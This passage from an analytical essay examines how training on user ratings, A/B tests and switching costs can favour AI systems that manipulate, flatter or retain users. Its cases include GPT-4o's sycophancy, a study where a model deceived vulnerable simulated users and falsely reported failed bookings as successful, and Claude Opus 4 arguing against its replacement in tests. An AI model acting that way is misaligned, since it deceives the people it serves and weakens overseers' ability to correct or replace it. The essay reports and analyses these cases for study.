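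Some drift was certain because the researchers had built it into the environment. A more accurate recommender might also change its users more just because it chooses articles better, so the researchers compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. When accuracy was above 60 per cent, recommenders from the outer loop still shifted their users more than the others did, but below 60 per cent they shifted them less.

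This nearly meets the first section's condition of equal merit. If anything, the comparison overstates the merit of the outer loop's recommenders, since reaching the same accuracy with easier users takes less skill. But the pattern held only when the types of user started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests did. A real news service may not meet either condition.

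### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* as a remedy. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so the benefit of cooperating goes to the next learner to arrive. Population-based training ranks learners against each other, so helping a rival lowers the cooperator's own position. In Price's terms, cooperation no longer covaries positively with fitness. There must be more copies of the environment than steps between rankings, so that learners are ranked before they return to a copy they have improved.

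Swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten that the algorithm ranked after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Swapping also kept every Q-learner from cooperating most of the time.

Swapping made no noticeable difference to the drift in the simulated news feed. Unlike the copies of the unit tests, which stay interchangeable, each copy of the news service develops its own mix of users and interests, so a recommender that suits one copy may do badly in the next. When the researchers used swapping without the outer loop, it mainly slowed learning, and they concluded that the method was unsuitable for this environment.

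### Systems that change what people want

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes gradually move towards whatever they expect to be shown. Some tastes were easier to serve because users who held them chose more predictably. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise long-run engagement.

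They then scored each recommender's choices by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if shown random items. A third recommender also optimised for the long term, but was trained on all three scores together.

| Recommender | By tastes at the time (engagement) | By original tastes | By tastes after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
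| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, trained on all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A company that ranked these recommenders by engagement would keep the second, which moved its users furthest from what they had originally wanted. If it ranked them by the sum of the three scores, it would keep the third. The third did well partly because it trained on the same scores that the researchers used to judge it. They also chose a setting that rewards manipulation, and noted that nobody had measured how much manipulation happens in practice.

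A company might be able to estimate such changes in users before release. Carroll and colleagues trained a model of the users on records of what they had seen and chosen. The model's scores differed from the true ones, sometimes by a lot, but ranked the long-run recommenders in the same order. If a model like this also works for real people, an outer loop could take changes in users into account when selecting what to keep.

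The short-sighted recommender did less damage in this simulation, but *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that companies cannot rely on short-sighted training and testing to prevent such damage. Standard reinforcement learning scores every action with a single fixed reward function. In the paper's version, the reward function depends on the user's state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

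In one of the paper's examples, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100. If the system shows them anyway, he becomes a believer and rates further ones at +100. Over two steps the loss and the gain cancel out. Over three or more, a system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings will convert him. The paper also proves a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about.

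Clickbait, by contrast, does well when only the next click counts. It loses users' trust, so a system with a longer horizon avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives them time to raise the score, but the score then also includes their delayed drawbacks, so no single horizon rules out every kind of influence.

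The same applies to the length of a product test. A test long enough to show users tiring of the chatbot's hints would also give them time to become dependent on the chatbot, and if they did, the results would favour the hints even more strongly.

Carroll and colleagues also compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve. A system that serves Bob's preferences at each moment is rewarded for converting him. Serving his initial preferences can lock him in, because the system will keep him a believer if he starts as one. The most cautious rule allows only behaviour that no version of Bob would rate below the system doing nothing, and in his case the only such behaviour is doing nothing. All eight either encouraged unwanted influence in some example or were too cautious to be useful.

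This is a problem for the definition of merit, which refers to the job that users want done. If a system changes what its users want, they may judge its merit differently after the change, even with full information, and "equal merit" then has no single meaning. The definition works better for the teaser, which most users would probably recognise as a trick both before and after a month of use.

### From learners to products

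A company that compares versions of a chatbot over several weeks and builds on the winner is also running an outer loop. If each user stays with one version for the whole test, that version benefits from any habit it creates in its users. The company could assign people to a random version at every visit, a form of context swapping, but that would make it harder to tell which version had brought them back.

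The outer loop could matter a good deal for chatbots, because the first stage of their training cannot reward delayed benefits. In this stage, a language model learns to predict existing text. The post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that such training takes no account of the consequences of the model's outputs, because the outputs do not affect the text it learns to predict. It adds that this no longer holds once models train on text that AI systems wrote.

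The unit tests needed large populations and frequent rankings, while a company might compare a handful of versions once a month. With so few versions, it is less likely that any of them has a useful trick by chance. But a model can also learn cliffhangers and flattery from human writing, where both are common, and engineers change a model's style on purpose. The small number of versions is therefore probably weaker protection than the unit tests suggest.

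Measurement noise is an even weaker safeguard for large companies. By the usual statistical standards, a company needs a little over 4,000 users per version to have a good chance of detecting the three-point gap in the first section's invented example. It is harder to find out which of the many differences between two real versions caused such a gap.

The biggest difference is that people read a product's outputs, whereas in the experiments the algorithm copied the winners without anyone looking at them. A person who saw a learner predict 0.6 for a number that averages zero would have noticed immediately. The simulated news feed would have been harder to catch, since each recommendation could look like a reasonable response to what the user already liked. A reviewer can spot a teaser in a single chatbot reply, but to notice that users' interests have narrowed, the company would have to follow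 the same people for months and compare them with similar people who used something else.

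## User feedback and live tests as selection

Some people at OpenAI who read the replies of a new version of ChatGPT in April 2025 reported that it felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it, then began withdrawing it three days later. Users had influenced that version in two ways. Their ratings served as a reward during training, and their behaviour in a live test helped the company decide which trained version to release. Either process can favour a trait that nobody requested.

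### Ratings as reward

ChatGPT users can mark a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how these marks can enter training. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text, train it on examples of ideal replies, and then apply reinforcement learning. The reward in this last stage combines signals of whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for the model's behaviour, and whether users like it.

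A lot depends on how much weight each signal gets. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.80 for quality and has a 60 per cent chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.75 and has a 70 per cent chance. If approval makes up a fifth of the total score, the candid reply wins by 0.76 to 0.74. If approval makes up half, the flattering reply wins by 0.725 to 0.70, and it wins whenever approval makes up more than a third. The engineers didn't ask for flattery at either setting, and they might have raised the weight of approval for the good reason that a thumbs-down often indicates a mistake.

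Users also give ratings before they see the results. Someone can rate advice on a business plan within seconds but may need a year to find out whether it was any good.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how far training on ratings could change a model's behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. In each round they trained the latest version on ratings of its own replies. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. In another setting, which involved booking tickets, it told users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed.

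At first, all the simulated users rewarded such replies. The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic, so that only 2 per cent of users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to identify these vulnerable users from cues in the conversation and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

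The winning habit in this experiment was worse than the alternative, so quality can't explain its success. It also passed from each version to the next, since each started from the one before. But the researchers measured approval in conversations of one or two exchanges and didn't test whether anyone came back. They also built the simulated users to reward harm. The experiment therefore shows what training can find if such users exist, but not how many real users are like that.

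### Live tests of whole versions

An A/B test compares whole models, so a version that codes better and flatters users more may win because of either trait, and the company then releases both. OpenAI runs these tests on a small number of users after a candidate has passed its other checks. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies people prefer, and patterns of use. Ratings and preferences measure approval, while patterns of use can show whether people return.

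Companies rarely publish return rates. Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, was an early exception. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used the app to test a filter on a chatbot built from GPT-J, a language model from 2021. They trained a smaller model on past conversations to predict how a user would react to a reply. The chatbot then drafted four replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the best predicted reaction. In their longest test, they gave separate groups of new users the chatbot with one of three filters or with none, and followed them for thirty days.

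| What the filter predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will go on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative to the chatbot without a filter. If 10 per cent of its users were still active on day 30, the best filter would have raised this to about 13 per cent.

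The filter that lengthened conversations most did least to bring people back, so a company that counted messages would have kept a different chatbot from one that counted returning users. Star ratings were also a poor guide. A filter trained to predict the top rating of four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2 per cent, within the margin of error. This may be because users gave four stars to 84 per cent of the replies they rated.

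The experiment by Irvine and colleagues is good evidence that choosing between replies can change later use, because it involved real people over a month, but it is weaker evidence of a self-promoting trait. The chatbot's job was to entertain, so people who came back may simply have been getting what they wanted, and the researchers did not separately measure how good the replies were. Ordinary quality of service also affected the results, as adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3 per cent. The company wanted engagement too, even if it didn't specify how the chatbot should produce it. The filter left the chatbot's weights unchanged, so no habit could pass to a successor through them. Irvine and colleagues did plan to train later chatbots on the conversations that the filter produced, which would have given habits a way to pass on.

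### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Two years later, OpenAI used both ratings in training and a live test before release for a much larger product, ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had already made several major updates to its personality and helpfulness. The April 2025 update combined changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

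OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This is the same shift in weights as in the business plan example, except that the changes could have caused it together even if none was large enough to do so alone. OpenAI also said that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies, and that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the same update, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

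The new version did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, and the A/B test suggested that users liked it. OpenAI also has experts talk to each model before release. Some said this one felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so the company had to choose between the good test results and the experts' vague concerns. It launched the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", a decision it later called wrong.

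The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. OpenAI later wrote that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

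OpenAI's account mentions patterns of use but doesn't say that return rates influenced the decision. That claim comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many candidates with slightly different recipes and put the few with the best intelligence and safety scores into the A/B test. Four employees said that one candidate, known to staff as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had thought HH felt off, being too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user.

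An OpenAI spokesperson said the company tracks how many people return to its chatbot because it takes this as evidence that they find it useful. This assumes that people return because the chatbot is good, which is the point in dispute.

If the unnamed employees are right, HH closely resembles the invented chatbot with the hints. It had a habit of prolonging conversations, its users came back more often, and the company chose it. But nobody has shown that HH and the other candidates were otherwise equally good. The engineers were also trying to improve its science, coding and memory, and people may have returned because of those improvements. Admitting only the highest-scoring candidates to the test would have narrowed the differences in quality without removing them. The company has not published the return rates, so we can't tell how large HH's advantage was.

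Some of the flattery may also have come from written instructions. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported a hacker's claim to have extracted the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before each conversation. The hacker said these included trying to match the user's "vibe". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes an OpenAI model designer as saying the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If so, the ratings and tests explain less of the behaviour, because part of it came from what a person wrote. OpenAI still withdrew the whole model after changing the instructions, which suggests that they weren't the only cause.

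### The reversal

HH was ChatGPT's default model for about three days. Users posted examples of its flattery, the press reported them, and OpenAI removed the model from every conversation with one decision. This is strong evidence against the idea that a self-promoting trait will persist once it has won a test. OpenAI corrected all carriers of the trait within days, whereas in the worked example from the second section, correcting 6 per cent of carriers per cycle was enough to eliminate a trait with a 6 per cent advantage.

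The complaints don't show that most users disliked the update. They came from the most vocal users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whereas an A/B test counts everyone in it equally. HH could have kept its higher return rate throughout those three days. The update failed because its flattery was ridiculous enough to attract attention, which led the developers to consider something other than the numbers that had favoured it.

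OpenAI's handling of a milder version supports this reading. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company went back to GG, a version from late March. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman, the chief executive, had said were too sycophantic. The company kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Sycophancy survived in this case because it came with those improvements, and a trait can persist in this way even if it does nothing to increase use.

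Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that telling a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Williams and colleagues had seen something like this in their simulations when they used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the model's results on safety tests but hardly reduced its harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations.

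Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI has avoided this. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that the company had published no technical details of its corrections and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

Averages can also hide harm to a few people. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In a test with 4,000 users per version, that would be about three and six people, respectively. Even if one version made all of them worse, the average rating would barely change, and they might return more often. It remains disputed how often chatbots cause such problems and how often people who already have them turn to a chatbot.

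### Competing for customers, voters and attention

HH differed from its rivals in too many ways to isolate the effect of flattery. Simulations can hold more of these differences constant. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, or social media posts from news articles. For each source text, a model wrote two messages, twenty simulated readers chose between them, and training reinforced the one that most readers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' reasons.

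The researchers then matched the trained models against the untrained ones on new source texts. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false claims and other problems. The table gives the results for the second version of the method.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
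| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows, even though the models were told to stay truthful. One pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. The largest relative increase was 189 per cent, for Qwen on social media, but more than 95 per cent of its posts still passed the check. Llama's posts became more accurate and also won more contests, so success with an audience doesn't always require deception.

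The link between winning customers and deceiving them is weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports a 6.3 per cent gain in sales alongside a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain comes from the simpler version of the method and the rise in deception from the other. With the simpler version, Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased from about nine to fifteen in 1,024, but its pitches won almost exactly half their contests, so winning customers can hardly explain the increase. Training another copy of the model on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change comes from further training alone.

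El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies. Populist language and misleading sales claims increased again. False claims in the election task did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

In one comparison, real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), close to the result with simulated customers. Both models described the same products, so product quality can't explain the difference. However, the trained model may just have written clearer descriptions, and the comparison doesn't show that false claims won anyone over. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims.

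The experiment covers only part of the process that could produce self-promoting systems. The readers chose once, so it measured approval rather than later use, and it had only one period of training, with no successors. It adds to the earlier work by Williams and colleagues by showing that false claims can increase when the audience merely picks the message it prefers, even when the researchers haven't designed any users to reward harm.

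### Choosing the best of many versions

A company can also gain an advantage just by entering many versions of a model in a contest. Chatbot Arena (also called LM Arena) is a website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site had let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested as many as 27 in one month before it released its Llama 4 models.

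Suppose that 27 versions are equally good and that their measured scores differ only by chance. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above the true level. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the company gains about 20 points by publishing only that score. Selection hasn't favoured any trait here, because the top version scored highest by chance and its successors won't inherit that advantage.

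In practice the versions probably differ, in which case a high score reflects a mixture of luck, quality and a style that voters like. The site did not guarantee that the public could use the version on its leaderboard, so the winning style might not reach any users. A company could reproduce the voters' tastes by training on their conversations. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test made from similar prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Several members of the team disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the site.

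Reporting on GPT-4o suggests that votes of this kind also influenced a widely used model. The source is a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that OpenAI had trained it on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena. One of the people who worked on the model described the rise in daily users as "a 'wow' bump".

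This is the closest evidence from a real product to a case where one model is used more later than another of equal merit. But science and reasoning are only part of merit. Most people ask ChatGPT for everyday help such as drafting an email, and a model can improve at this without getting better at science. The article also gives no figures for the increase in use.

The case is more informative about inheritance, because the training recipe passed from one version to the next. According to the same people, the model's success led engineers to keep relying on users' choices when they trained later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe. Even after developers have removed flattery from a particular model, a recipe that rewards whatever users prefer can produce it again.

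### What OpenAI says it measures now

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release checks and promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when A/B results were good. Such tests had been possible since at least 2022, when its competitor Anthropic developed one. In its shorter statement, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback. Like a longer product test, this would detect flattery that people tire of, but might not detect dependence.

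GPT-5, which OpenAI described as "less effusively agreeable", disappointed many users, and the company soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included a 5 per cent increase in daily users by the end of the year. In a December memo, Altman called for "better use of user signals" and gave first place on LM Arena as an example of what this should achieve.

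The company told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances feedback with expert review and safety tests. It doesn't publish the weight it gives to each, so outsiders can't tell which side of the tipping point those weights are on. Fortune (2026) reported that people attached to GPT-4o found GPT-5.2, the newest model at the time, comparatively cold, so at least the more obvious warmth did not fully carry over.

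According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, made 52.5 per cent fewer hallucinated (invented) claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions in fields such as medicine and law. The company also reported 37.3 per cent fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Complaints about mistakes are a better guide to a model's merit than ratings of how much users like its replies. OpenAI added that the model avoids unnecessary follow-up questions when people ask for casual advice. Such questions can prolong a conversation, so the developers seem willing to remove at least some habits that might increase use, provided that they notice them.

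## Why a deployed system becomes hard to replace

When a better system arrives, people may sensibly delay replacing one that won an earlier live test, because switching takes time and money. If the old system's own behaviour makes switching slower or more expensive, it stays in use longer than its merit justifies.

### A rule for replacement

It pays to replace a system when the gain from the new one exceeds the cost of switching. If the new system is worth *g* more per year, its owner expects to use it for *T* years, and switching costs *C*, the condition is:

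$$gT > C$$

Suppose two firms use equally good AI assistants to answer customers' emails. One assistant stores its notes on customers in ordinary documents, while the other stores them in a memory that no other system can read. A new assistant comes out that would be worth £60,000 a year more to either firm, and both firms expect to replace it after a year. Switching would cost the first firm £40,000, so it switches. Switching would cost the second firm £120,000 because it would also have to rebuild its notes, so it keeps an assistant it knows is worse. Since the two old assistants were equally good, only the format of the notes explains why one of them is still in use.

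The second firm will eventually replace its assistant. If a new assistant comes out every year, each worth £60,000 a year more than the last, the old one falls further behind each year. The table shows a firm's average yearly loss at different switching intervals. This loss is the switching cost, spread over the interval, plus the value the firm misses by using an outdated system.

| Firm switches every | Loss if switching costs £40,000 | If it costs £120,000 | If it costs £480,000 |
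|---|---|---|---|
| Year | £40,000 | £120,000 | £480,000 |
| 2 years | £50,000 | £90,000 | £270,000 |
| 3 years | £73,000 | £100,000 | £220,000 |
| 4 years | £100,000 | £120,000 | £210,000 |
| 5 years | £128,000 | £144,000 | £216,000 |

The best interval between replacements is one year at the lowest switching cost, two years at the middle one and four years at the highest. The general formula is about √(2*C*/*g*) years, so a system stays in use twice as long only if the switching cost quadruples. As long as progress continues at this pace, lock-in can delay the replacement of an inferior system but is unlikely to prevent it.

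The rule also assumes that whoever decides to switch bears the switching costs. When a developer retires a model, users bear most of those costs. The developer saves the expense of running the old model and has to consider the users' costs only if they complain or leave.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, after 451 days (Wu 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). It also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users, who began to protest within hours. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within a day (Techzine, *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*), and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement (ITPro, *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users*). OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice on 29 January 2026 and retired GPT-4o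 from ChatGPT on 13 February, so the protest had delayed the removal by 190 days.

OpenAI (2026) explained the decision by saying that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to a new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. Posts from the time mention both. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o on X from the week or so after the removal. About 13 per cent described dependence on the model for work, and 27 per cent described an emotional attachment to it. One person had treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business. Another wrote that their companion, Rui, was "not Rui" without GPT-4o.

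Few of these people wrote about moving to another company's chatbot. Lai suggests that they saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, so moving it elsewhere made no sense to them. This is an unusual barrier to switching, because a rival can't lower it by offering a better product or a tool for importing old chats.

Wu found a similar pattern in 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Only 2.3 per cent of the posts with enough content to classify were mainly about alternatives. Trust or a continuing relationship came up in 37 per cent of the posts with a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and the claim that nothing else was equivalent came up in 28 per cent. Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, for the main sorting of the posts.

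Both studies collected posts under a hashtag that called for keeping the model, so they describe the protesters rather than users in general. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. OpenAI said that 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. As with o3 and GPT-4.5, only paying customers could choose the model. If OpenAI counted all users and one in twenty paid, 0.1 per cent would be 2 per cent of those who had the choice. That is a small minority, but it had been enough to bring the model back in August.

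Some of the anger was about how OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Lai counted 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed". About half of them also made demands about users' rights, compared with 15 per cent of posts with little or no language about lost choice. The sample is small, but it suggests that a developer can reduce opposition by giving notice and leaving the old model available for a time. To that extent, GPT-4o was hard to replace because of how OpenAI handled the change, not because of anything the model did.

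It is hard to tell how far the attachment reflected merit. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, draws on research into companion apps to interpret the protest as grief rather than a rational judgement about lost capability. It also mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. But in some of the posts Lai quotes, users complain that GPT-5 was less creative and less reliable for complex work. People may also reasonably want a chatbot to have a warm manner.

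### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps make it harder to leave even a single conversation. In the tests described in the first section, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* found emotional pressure in an average of 37.4 per cent of replies to a goodbye on five of the six apps, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, produced no such replies. It belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium add-ons at the time, so commercial incentives may explain part of the difference. One exception can't establish this, but it does show that an AI companion need not pressure users to stay.

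The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. Each person received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and could then keep chatting for up to ten minutes or leave at any time.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
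|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Complaint that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Offer to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The most effective reply was much like the invented chatbot's hints. People answered it largely out of curiosity, and answered the other replies out of anger, often to object. Enjoyment did not explain the effect of any reply. Coders read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that three-quarters of the users had restated their intention to leave. Many answered out of politeness, including some whom the chatbot had pretended to restrain.

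This is good evidence that a reply can prolong use without giving people something they enjoy, since the researchers assigned the replies at random, but it covers only one session. In a further experiment, manipulative replies made people more inclined to stop using the app. The hook added 82 seconds, or 9 per cent, to a session of about 15 minutes. Even if it did so in every session, total use would fall if it drove away more than about 8 per cent of users. A company that measures the length of sessions could therefore keep a hook that reduces its chatbot's use over a year.

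### Anthropic's retired models

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) lists the loss to users attached to a model among the downsides of retiring it. The company promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences about future models, but did not promise to act on them. A retired model is not in use, but keeping its weights makes it possible to bring it back.

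Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat app and to developers on request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company chose this model partly because many users loved it and partly because it was interesting to study. When Anthropic asked the model about its preferences, its answers expressed an interest in sharing its reflections outside conversations with users, so the company gave it a weekly newsletter for at least three months. The model's character, and even its statements about its own retirement, led to some further use.

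Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models. It says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number, so it can't keep them all. If it kept choosing the models people loved most, being lovable would give a model a lasting advantage. But for people who prefer Opus 3's character, this advantage is at least partly merited.

The company also describes fictional tests in which Claude Opus 4 argued against its replacement and misbehaved when the scenario left no other option. As the first section explained, such tests cannot show that selection favours resistance. Resistance may even be declining, since Fiora Starlight (2026) reports in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that newer models are considerably less averse to retirement than older ones. Starlight, writing on behalf of a research lab that objects to how companies retire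 models, suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developers. A simpler explanation is that training reduced the aversion, since Anthropic says it deals with such behaviour partly through training. In the Price equation, this would count as correction between one version and the next.

### Dependence inside organisations

Firms build models into their software and working habits, sometimes without knowing which model they rely on. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warned website owners that the AI plug-ins on their sites might run on GPT-4o mini. OpenAI plans to remove that model on 14 January 2027 from its API, the interface other software uses to call its models. A firm that learns it relies on the model only when a plug-in fails has to find the cause before it can replace the model.

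The technical change is often small. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a guide for developers, most code needs only the new model's name. Some programs also need different settings, because the new models don't accept a few that the old ones did. Switching is harder for a customer that has fine-tuned a model, which means training it further on the customer's own data. The fine-tuned version stops working on the same day as the model it was built on.

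Differences in behaviour can be harder to deal with. AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026), a newsletter article, points out that two models with identical benchmark scores can write differently enough to break the software that reads their answers or change a product's tone. Firms therefore have to test a new model on their own work before relying on it. OpenAI lets large organisations turn on some older models for a limited period while they adapt, according to its help page *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Neither TecAdmin nor AI Central measured what a typical switch costs.

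Stored information also makes a system harder to replace. Wu cites a 2016 argument by Engels that customers who can't take their data elsewhere become locked in and lose bargaining power when prices or services change. A firm whose assistant keeps notes in its own memory is in this position. This can happen without anyone planning it, since the assistant might store notes that way just because it is quicker.

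These costs should make firms reluctant to change models, but the developer of a hosted model decides how long it stays available. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice, and many of the models it lists lasted about a year. The company retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, one year after the date in the model's name. AI Central cites an estimate that the typical life of a model has fallen from 18–24 months to 6–12 months. Forced retirements don't show how often firms would switch by choice, and some firms would presumably have kept the old model.

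Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download them. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) recommends running one on a company's own server to avoid forced changes. The company then decides when to replace the model, so high switching costs could keep an inferior one in use for years.

### Locked into a product, a model or a trait

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it kept people's old conversations. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, these continue with a newer model by default, and custom versions of ChatGPT built on a retired model move automatically to the closest successor. A user with two years of saved conversations therefore has a reason to stay with ChatGPT, but those conversations don't help keep a particular model in service.

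The costs of switching differ in what they protect.

| Source of the cost | What it mainly protects | What can remove the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Saved chats and memory | The product | A way to take the data to a rival |
| Prompts and software adjusted to one model | The model | Testing and rewriting |
| Fine-tuning | The underlying model | Training a new version |
| Attachment to a chatbot's manner | The model, or the manner itself | A successor with the same manner |
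| Loss of human skill | AI systems in general | Training people again |

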